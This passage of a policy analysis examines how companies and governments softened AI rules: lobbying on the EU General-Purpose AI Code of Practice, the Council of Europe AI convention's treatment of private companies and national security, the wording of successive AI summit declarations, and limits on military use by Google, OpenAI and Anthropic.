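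| Kind of request | Joint paper on the second draft | Microsoft on the third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer commitments | Delete the commitments to assess whether a company follows its own safety framework and to document how it follows the Code | Merge overlapping commitments; make reports of near-misses voluntary |
| Feasibility conditions | Require "reasonable efforts" instead of "best efforts" to respect copyright holders' opt-outs | Describe how harmful training data is handled only where this is technically feasible |
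| Less outside assessment | Make it optional, restrict assessors' access and stop them publishing results | Encourage it instead of requiring it |
| Narrower scope | Remove large-scale discrimination from the compulsory risks | Remove harmful manipulation; test only in languages that the provider claims to support |

The companies sometimes wanted more precise wording. In the joint paper they objected to a security measure that would apply "once available and practical", because nobody could tell when that would be. They also complained that the draft did not define the "reasonable period of time" for answering the AI Office. They had reason to want precision there, because vague words can burden a company when a regulator will interpret them. But in the same paper they asked for outside assessment only where a model posed "substantial" additional risk, a word that would have given them more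 leeway.

The draft had signatories commit to "following" future guidance from the AI Office. The companies wanted to change this to "considering", which would have made the commitment much weaker. Their objection was fair, because signatories would have been promising to obey guidance that did not exist yet. The drafters could have met that objection by letting signatories review new guidance before it bound them.

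Several other objections were sound. Microsoft opposed requiring companies to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on safety work. This requirement would have measured effort instead of results and penalised companies that automated their tests. Microsoft also opposed listing qualifications such as a PhD for internal evaluators, since nobody had shown that a doctorate makes someone better at testing models.

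The general complaint about burden is less convincing for companies of this size. Miles Brundage, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, reviewed the same draft in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He concluded that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, although he had other concerns about the text.

### Discrimination: a request the drafters adopted

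The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. In the joint paper, the companies asked for it to be removed. They argued that discrimination depends heavily on how a customer uses a model, which makes it "especially difficult to measure at the model layer". For example, a bank's loan system and a poetry app may run on the same model, but only the loan system can refuse somebody credit.

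The third draft moved discrimination to "other types of risk for potential consideration". Companies would have to assess it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

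The final text met the companies' main request. It requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides whether discrimination by its model counts as one.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had made this request in identical wording and concluded that they had coordinated. The companies that endorsed the joint paper called it their "shared feedback", which supports that conclusion.

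The companies' coordination does not prove that their request caused the change. Their joint paper refers to an open question in the chairs' own feedback form about removing discrimination, so the chairs were apparently already considering it. The phrase about high-impact capabilities also comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and a drafter could have taken it from there without any lobbying. The companies may have persuaded the chairs or merely agreed with a decision the chairs were about to make.

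### Outside assessment: a request they adopted in part

The second draft included a commitment to external risk assessment. In *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page brief for members of the German parliament, Google said that requiring external assessments at every stage of development was undifferentiated and bureaucratic. In the joint paper, the companies wanted external assessment to be "only optional", and encouraged only if a company both lacked the expertise and could not show that its model posed no additional risk.

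The companies objected most firmly to the draft's provision for outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings. The companies called this "a red line" and wanted to limit evaluators to an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Their security concern was reasonable, because each additional person with deep access creates another way for someone to steal a model. But evaluators who see only a model's answers may miss dangers that those answers don't reveal.

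The companies also wanted to stop external assessors from publishing results, saying that publication could discourage cooperation. This request is harder to justify on security grounds, because a narrower rule could have let assessors publish their conclusions without revealing trade secrets or dangerous details.

After the third draft, Microsoft repeated the request that the Code encourage outside assessment but not require it. It pointed out that a recital of the AI Act allows internal or external testing, and that few experts were qualified to do the work. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes what the final text requires instead, and the table compares that text with Microsoft's proposal.

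| | Microsoft's proposal, April 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Optional | Required |
| Comparison with existing models | Encouraged only if the model poses additional risks | Exempt if the company demonstrates that the model is "similarly safe" to one that complies |
| Expertise inside the company | Encouraged only if the company lacks it | No exemption for having it |
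| Supply of assessors | Encouraged only if the company can find qualified ones | Exempt if the company cannot appoint one |

Two of Microsoft's three conditions have close equivalents in the final text. However, Microsoft's proposal would have let a company decline an outside assessment even if it met all three conditions, while the Code requires one unless the company can show that an exemption applies. The Code has no exemption for in-house expertise, and this matters most because the largest developers could nearly always have claimed it.

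These exemptions are better than "where feasible" because an outsider can at least ask for the comparison between two models or for evidence that the company searched for an assessor. They could still cover many models. If a company releases a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, how often outsiders test them will depend on what counts as "similarly safe".

Microsoft may not be the source of the conditions in the Code that resemble its own. The companies' joint paper had already put a test based on additional risk in quotation marks, which suggests that the second draft contained something like it. An exemption for a lack of assessors also addresses a practical problem that any drafter might have noticed.

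### Manipulation: a request they refused

Microsoft also wanted to move "harmful manipulation" from the third draft's compulsory risks to a list of factors that companies would be encouraged to consider. It argued mainly that manipulation was "contextual and/or heavily influenced by system-level deployment decisions", and so difficult to measure in the model itself. This repeated the joint paper's argument about discrimination almost word for word. Microsoft added that the AI Act already prohibits some manipulative AI systems.

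This time the drafters did not give way, and the final text includes harmful manipulation as one of its four compulsory risks. Nearly the same argument had opposite results, which is evidence that the chairs did not simply delete whatever large companies disliked. The difference also makes the treatment of discrimination harder to explain on technical grounds alone. A model's persuasive power may be easier to test before release than discrimination, or the chairs may have thought manipulation was closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk. They have not explained the difference, and a confidentiality agreement prevents them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

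The companies also lost the argument over when risks must be assessed. In the joint paper, they argued that a separate assessment before deployment was unnecessary if a provider had already addressed the risks during training. The final text requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", although companies need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate".

### Copyright and the evidence for influence

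The clearest signs of influence are in the copyright rules. The second draft would have required companies to carry out copyright "due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. In the joint paper, the companies asked for this measure to be removed because the makers of public datasets often provide little information and may not provide a contact. The third draft instead required companies to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final copyright chapter has no separate measure on such datasets.

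According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model" also became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* described the copyright section as keeping the second draft's core measures "in a simplified and clearer form", but the simpler wording also required less.

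The changes went in the direction that AI companies wanted, and the wording resembled theirs. Authors and publishers had wanted stricter rules, so the changes cannot be explained by everybody asking for the same thing. However, the drafters refused some of the requests in the joint paper. For instance, the companies questioned the need for a contact point for copyright complaints, but the final chapter still requires one.

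Other changes have more possible influences. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the number of commitments from 21 to 18, and the final text has 12. Google and Microsoft wanted a shorter Code, as did many others. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, and in BDI's *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), German industry complained of costly reporting. Merging two commitments also reduces the count without necessarily removing a duty.

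Matching changes are therefore only partial evidence of influence. The register is also biased because it contains written requests to German officials but omits what companies said in the provider workshops and what their critics sent to the chairs.

### Who signed

Twenty-six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the code in summer 2025. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. This structure let xAI sign only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The timeline in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Meta refused to sign.

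Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its top lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes. Changes followed, but Meta still did not sign. Google had also cast doubt on signing and had objected to required outside assessment. It signed a text that kept the requirement, so removing it was not a condition of Google's signature, despite what the companies had implied during the drafting.

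BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the final text's additional flexibility and better protection of trade secrets but was still concerned about some provisions. CCIA, a technology lobby group, thought the text was too prescriptive. Euronews (2025) had reported in March that publishers and other rights-holders were also unhappy, so dissatisfaction on both sides is weak evidence of whether the balance was right.

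### How industry influence works

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how companies might influence the rules and which outcomes would count as regulatory capture. The experts worried most about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave some goals too much weight.

The interviewees named six main channels of influence. Their answers show what experts believed, but the study did not trace particular clauses, so the Code is a useful test of those beliefs.

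| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 | Evidence from the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers focus on | 15 | Considerable: companies presented strict rules as a threat to innovation |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 | Strong: written requests, several followed by matching changes |
| Academic capture, or influence through research and its funding | 10 | Limited: the chairs were meant to have no financial interests, but CEPS had corporate members |
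| Information management, or control over what policymakers know | 9 | Some: companies made technical claims in workshops closed to other groups |
| Cultural capture through status, or deference to prestigious companies | 7 | None in the published record |
| Media capture, or influence over news coverage | 7 | None in the published record |

Companies' influence on the political agenda is difficult to separate from changes in politicians' own views. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". But the Commission had already made competitiveness a priority. Companies may have helped to create that priority, and they certainly wrote their requests to suit it. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates corporations, argues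 that large technology companies have gone well beyond ordinary lobbying in trying to weaken earlier EU laws.

Information management is a more specific worry, because a regulator with few engineers may have to take a company's word that a test is technically impossible. The safety chairs asked for an AI safety unit of 100 people and a team within the AI Office to track developments in the most advanced models. Both would help the Commission check such claims without excluding companies from the discussion.

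The six channels do not capture two other forms of pressure in this case well. First, companies were free not to sign, which made their approval valuable to the Commission. Second, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. The Commission then had to weigh a dispute with an ally as well as the companies' objections, and comparing drafts cannot separate their effects.

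## Governments' interests in declarations and treaties

In its letter about the EU Code, the American government tried to soften another government's rules. Governments also loosen texts they expect to sign themselves. A government racing a rival to build AI does not want to slow down alone, and one whose companies lead the industry may resist duties that would fall mainly on them. Armies and intelligence services want to use AI without accounting for it to foreign officials. A government hosting international talks may give up strict wording it wants because it needs other states' signatures.

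Governments seldom admit such motives in the texts. But the Council of Europe published several drafts of its 2024 AI convention, and journalists reported which governments threatened not to sign it.

### Companies under the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, also took part in negotiating the treaty. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended as observers.

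The earliest published draft was the firmest on companies. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from January, applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from July, did not mention the distinction between public and private actors, so it covered companies too.

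By then the dispute was public. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported in June that an American-led push to exclude private companies might make the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on". In December the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three rival versions of the clause:

- The convention applies to everyone, with no separate rule for companies.
- It applies to public authorities, and states take "appropriate steps" on private companies.
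- It applies to everyone, but states address the risks from companies "progressively".

The next round of talks, in January 2024, ended in stalemate. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They wanted it to cover companies only in states that opted in. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* describes the same division in the final talks, with Canada, Japan and Britain backing the United States. A March 2024 draft on the website of the Council's parliamentary assembly (PACE) already contains a compromise.

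Under the final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September, states "shall apply" the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, states "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each state must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main duties to these companies or by "taking other appropriate measures".

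Suppose a public job centre and a private recruitment firm use the same software to reject applicants. Any state that ratifies the convention must give the job centre's applicants enough information to contest a decision that significantly affects their human rights. If the state has chosen to apply the main duties to companies, it must do the same for the firm's applicants. If it has chosen "other appropriate measures", it might instead publish guidance for recruiters and argue that this is appropriate.

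This is a discretion clause, though a better one than "where appropriate" alone, because outsiders can see from the declaration which option a state has chosen. The state does not have to give reasons, and it can change its declaration "at any time", including from the stricter option to the looser one.

The case for government influence is strong here because the January 2023 draft was firmer, reporters recorded who wanted it changed, and the final text moved in that direction. However, the committee's chair wrote that draft as a basis for talks, so the states never retreated from wording they had agreed to. The United States also did not get everything it asked for. An opt-in would have let a state do nothing about private companies, but the final text requires every state to address them in some way.

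The reports show what these governments wanted more clearly than why they wanted it. The obvious explanation for the American position is a wish to protect American companies, but this explains less about Canada and Japan, which had no AI companies on the same scale. Other possible reasons are that human rights treaties traditionally place duties on states, and that American governments have long struggled to get such treaties through the Senate, which must approve them by a two-thirds vote.

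The wish for an American signature may also have affected the process. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* relays a Euractiv report that the United States proposed a closed drafting committee. The states never formally decided on the proposal, but the Council's secretariat recorded it in the minutes as if they had. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the Americans had pressured the secretariat, which wanted them to sign for diplomatic reasons.

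### National security and defence

The January 2023 draft excluded national defence but had no general exemption for national security. The July draft dropped the defence exclusion and still had no general exemption for national security. It allowed exceptions to its principles only where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them, but the grounds for exceptions included security, public safety and "important economic and financial interests of the State".

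By December the states were choosing between several exemptions for national security. The loosest would have protected any measures that a state itself "determines are necessary" for its security. Others covered only "essential" security interests, and only if the state acted consistently with international law. The draft does not name the governments behind each exemption.

The final text avoids the loosest version, but it is broader than the others in three ways. It drops the word "essential". It exempts activities "related to" protecting national security, whereas one of the December options exempted only systems used "to protect" it. It also replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the "if" version, a surveillance programme that broke international law would lose the exemption. The final wording may only express an assumption that states will comply, so it is less clear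 whether a state that broke the law would lose the exemption.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), it applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activity. A private contractor's work for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a court could read the clause more narrowly. States also remain bound by their other human rights treaties.

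The convention excludes national defence entirely, with no condition about international law. This wording is not necessarily a victory for defence ministries, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already excludes national defence from the organisation's scope in almost the same words. The EU's AI Act has similar exclusions, so the United States was not alone in wanting freedom of action in this area.

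### What else the states softened

The dispute over companies drew most of the attention, but other duties changed as well.

| Subject | 2023 drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | People have "a right to human review" of decisions that affect their rights (January) | "Effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", with no mention of human review |
| Knowing that a system is AI | People have "the right to know" (January) | States "shall seek to ensure" that people are told, "as appropriate for the context" |
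| Safety | States ensure that "adequate safety" requirements "are in place" (January) | States take measures, "as appropriate", to "promote the reliability" of systems |
| Bans | States put in place "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses (July and December) | States "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" |
| Health and environment | A separate article requires states to protect both (January) | A mention in the preamble |

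Every operative clause in the last column except the one on the environment still contains "shall", but that word alone doesn't show how much a clause requires. The earlier clause on bans required states to create some legal means of banning uses of AI, whereas a state can comply with the final version by considering a ban and deciding that none is needed. The final version also applies only to uses that the state itself "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

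The states weakened only some of the provisions. The December draft put people's right to complain to an authority in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. The final text includes that right, along with a duty to label or otherwise identify AI-generated content. States must also set up independent bodies to oversee compliance. They face no fines, but within two years of joining they must report their progress to the other parties, including what they have done about companies.

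### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Summit declarations create no legal duties, so governments may be freer to word them boldly than they are with treaties. The declaration from the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was fairly bold about the danger. Later declarations attracted more signatures and gave safety less space.

| Summit | Who signed | Typical verbs | Place of safety |
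|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" | The main subject, with a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | "affirm", "commend", "note" | One adjective among seven in a list of priorities, and a short passage on trust |
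| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | "recognise", "take note" | Part of one theme out of seven, mostly in terms of security and trust |

The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of the most advanced AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, while the main safety clauses of the OECD and UNESCO recommendations do not name a responsible party. The governments themselves promise much less. They resolve to cooperate and support research, and they accept that national policies may differ. They only "encourage" developers to explain how they will measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

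The emphasis began to shift at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where the governments' declaration described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and companies made separate safety commitments. In Paris, the signatories commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety and said "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Noting a commitment is weaker than endorsing it, and does not oblige a government to do anything if a company breaks it.

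In New Delhi, the signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. They recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry and took note of several voluntary projects. This declaration would be hard for a government to break, because recognising and taking note require no action after signing.

The hosts gave the summits different subjects ("AI Safety" in Britain, "AI Action" in France and "AI Impact" in India), so the changing verbs do not prove that governments had stopped worrying about safety. India also invited many countries whose main concern was getting access to AI. A government with no leading AI company may find a text about cheap computing power and worker training more useful than one about dangerous capabilities in another country's laboratories.

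The two governments that refused to sign the declaration in Paris had nearly opposite objections. On the face of it, the United States objected that such texts lead to too much regulation, and Britain that this one was too vague. The American vice-president, JD Vance, did not address specific clauses, but he told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A British government spokesperson said the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

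Some critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, but the British government denied this. It did sign separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change fits its stated interest in national security, though it would also have pleased the US government.

### Trump's statement and the Manchester Compact

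President Trump restated the American position at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled superintelligence, his preferred term for AI.

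Reports differ on one word of this quote. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, also has "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" instead. The word matters because a government that opposes only globalist regulation can still pass strict laws at home, and opposing robust regulation rules those out too. Two of the three reports have "robust", but "globalist" would fit Trump's record, since he has repeatedly rejected international governance of AI, arguing that it could hold the United States back in its race with China.

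The practical meaning is unclear in either version because, as IANS notes, the remarks did not identify a law to oppose or a rule to withdraw. The American government also supported some regulation. Days earlier, Business Standard reports, it had moved to require licences for sending advanced American chips from data centres in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to customers there. Competition with China gives the government a reason both to restrict China's access to chips and to oppose rules for American developers.

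In September, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, had announced that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker an international agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an "honest broker". On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and said that humans "must always retain control over AI systems".

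The government has published no draft of the compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) contains only an outline of four "guardrails" and a promise that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The outline is a press release, not a legal text, but it shows which choices the drafters still have to make.

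| Guardrail in outline | What a draft would have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Who has to be able to step in, and whether a developer may release a system if nobody can |
| Developers are open about risks and "quick to report incidents" | What counts as an incident, who receives the report and how soon |
| Independent experts "can check" that developers are managing the risks | Whether developers must give them access, and what follows from a bad result |
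| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | What anyone has to do |

The same press release shows how much firmer a government's rules can be at home. It describes a British cybersecurity bill that would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that don't comply. The compact could also replace "quick" with "within 24 hours", but other governments would have to agree to that deadline.

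Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will put an international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. An international standard would spare British companies stricter rules than their competitors face. But any government able to delay the agreement can also delay the British law.

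### Breadth and depth

Negotiators often defend weak wording as necessary for wide agreement. According to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, the more rigid a human rights treaty's provisions are, the fewer states ratify it. The paper found that the AI convention appeared to follow this pattern, because negotiators needed to keep Canada, Japan and the United States involved.

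The argument is stronger if the parties can tighten the text later. Villalobos and Maas (2024) explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a *framework convention* is designed for this. States first accept loosely specified duties, then add detail through further agreements called protocols. The best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention required no state to cut any particular chemical, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set cuts with deadlines, which governments later strengthened.

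The climate convention of 1992 began in a similar way but was less successful. Its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The ozone negotiators had advantages that the climate negotiators lacked: a small number of manufacturers, workable substitutes for the chemicals, and limits on trade with countries that stayed out. The AI convention has no such trade limits, and nothing can replace the most capable models the way one refrigerant can replace another.

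Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's abstract wording does not necessarily make its obligations less robust. The European Convention on Human Rights is also abstract, and judges have drawn detailed duties from it over seven decades. But that convention has a court to which individuals can apply, while the AI convention relies on a conference of its parties.

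PACE hoped that this conference would "foster advances over time, through reporting requirements and peer pressure". In the same opinion, approved unanimously, the assembly called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention to them in full.

The first half of the bargain worked, since all five governments that had threatened to stay out signed the looser text. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the opening day in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty could have entered into force without them, because it needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. The negotiators could have had a strict treaty among a few willing states, but it would not have covered the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

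The Biden administration signed the treaty for the United States, however, and a signature does not bind a state until it ratifies. A president who opposes robust regulation, or even just globalist regulation, is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve a European human rights treaty on AI. The concession to the United States remains in the text permanently, even though its benefit depended on who won the next election.

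The best evidence of tightening comes from the EU. In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a declaration that would commit the EU to apply the convention's main duties to private companies, through the AI Act and other EU laws. PACE had asked for this, and it shows that willing parties can go further than a loose text requires. But the AI Act already bound those companies. The convention is therefore likely to be stricter in countries that already have such laws, where it adds less, than in countries that don't.

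The summits are harder to reconcile with the argument that governments use a broad first agreement to prepare a deeper one, because the summit texts became looser as more signatories joined. If the argument held here, the New Delhi declaration should have been firmer than Bletchley's. Supporters of the summits can reply that the firmer steps happened elsewhere. Several governments founded AI safety institutes, an international panel of scientists began to report on the risks, and companies published safety frameworks after Seoul. The Bletchley summit probably helped with all of this, even though its declaration required little.

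The Paris declaration shows that weaker wording does not reliably attract signatures. It committed signatories to less on safety than the Bletchley declaration had, yet two governments that had signed in 2023 declined to sign it, and one of them complained that it was too vague. The United States refused more because of a change of president than because of any particular clause, so softer wording probably would not have changed its decision.

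Britain will face the same choice over the Manchester Compact. G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, a higher threshold than the 90% at Asilomar, and the group includes both the United States and China. Wording that every member accepts may well say that independent experts "can" check developers' work without requiring anyone to give them access. Leaders could instead proceed without a member, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration although the United States had boycotted the summit. A compact adopted without the United States could be stricter, but it would not bind the government with the most power over the companies concerned.

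## Limits on military use

The Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act both exclude national defence, so limits on military AI come mainly from the general laws of war, armed forces' own policies and suppliers' terms. Unlike most of these suppliers' other customers, a government can change the rules that a contract refers to, keep its use of the product secret and penalise a company that refuses its conditions.

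Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all set limits on military use of their AI. Google and OpenAI later loosened theirs. Anthropic kept two of its limits and lost its contracts with the US Defense Department.

### Google's list

In 2018 Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract and, according to AP, published its AI Principles days later.

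The principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, a news report from the time, gives its four items:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm"
- weapons, and anything else with a "principal purpose or implementation" of causing or directly facilitating injury to people
- systems that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
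- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The first item on Google's list let the company go ahead with a risky technology where "we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", as Digital Trends quotes it, so it was not a red line. The item on weapons was much firmer because it had no exception for feasibility or benefits. If Google had started selling missile guidance systems, anyone could have seen that it had broken its word.

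Even so, the list did not clearly exclude Project Maven, the work that had prompted it. The principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in drone footage is arguably analysis, although an officer may use the result to choose a target. Critics could have replied that this use directly facilitates injury. Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas.

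On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights.

Google still says what it "will" do, but it now promises to follow a process instead of refusing certain work. International law permits many weapons, so a company can respect it and still build them. Google can decide how much oversight is "appropriate". If the user is an army, its goals may include injuring people. The privacy group EPIC criticised the new wording as vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

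Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. Fortune (2025) reports that they described a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. This is a serious argument for helping democratic armies but a weaker one for deleting the whole list, because Google could have made an exception for democracies' defence and kept its promise on surveillance.

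When AFP asked Google about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to a blog post that did not mention the deleted promises, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025). The deletion was therefore a *silent change*, a material change that an author leaves out of its own account of a revision. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) explains that Bloomberg's reporters identified the missing passage from screenshots.

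AFP also noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is consistent with Google wanting to please the new government, but also with its stated reasons. In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers asked for restrictions on military use of the company's Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026).

### OpenAI's 2024 policy change

OpenAI had loosened its rules a year before Google. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The revised policy barred customers from using OpenAI's services to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

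The old rule banned all military use, while the new one banned only certain kinds. An army could now use ChatGPT for payroll or translation, which few people would object to. Other cases became harder to judge. A planner who schedules ammunition deliveries, for example, is not using a weapon but is helping to supply people who are. The old rule banned that work too, so no one had to decide how close it was to the fighting.

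### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department left a fuller record because it went to court. The department now also calls itself the Department of War, and its head, Pete Hegseth, uses the title Secretary of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed, mostly undisputed history.

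American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce these terms technically, so it relied on the department to follow them.

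In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), publicly defended the limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved.

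The second limit was provisional. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on making them reliable. Neither limit depended on what the law allowed, but both left room for interpretation, since "mass" has no number attached and people disagree about how much human involvement makes a weapon less than autonomous.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. The department still wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". If both sides were sincere, they were arguing more about who could rule out future uses than about planned ones.

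### The penalty and the court cases

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if the company refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

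Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally applied the label, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

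Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its lawyers brought two cases because the department had relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's interpretation of the second law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
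|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
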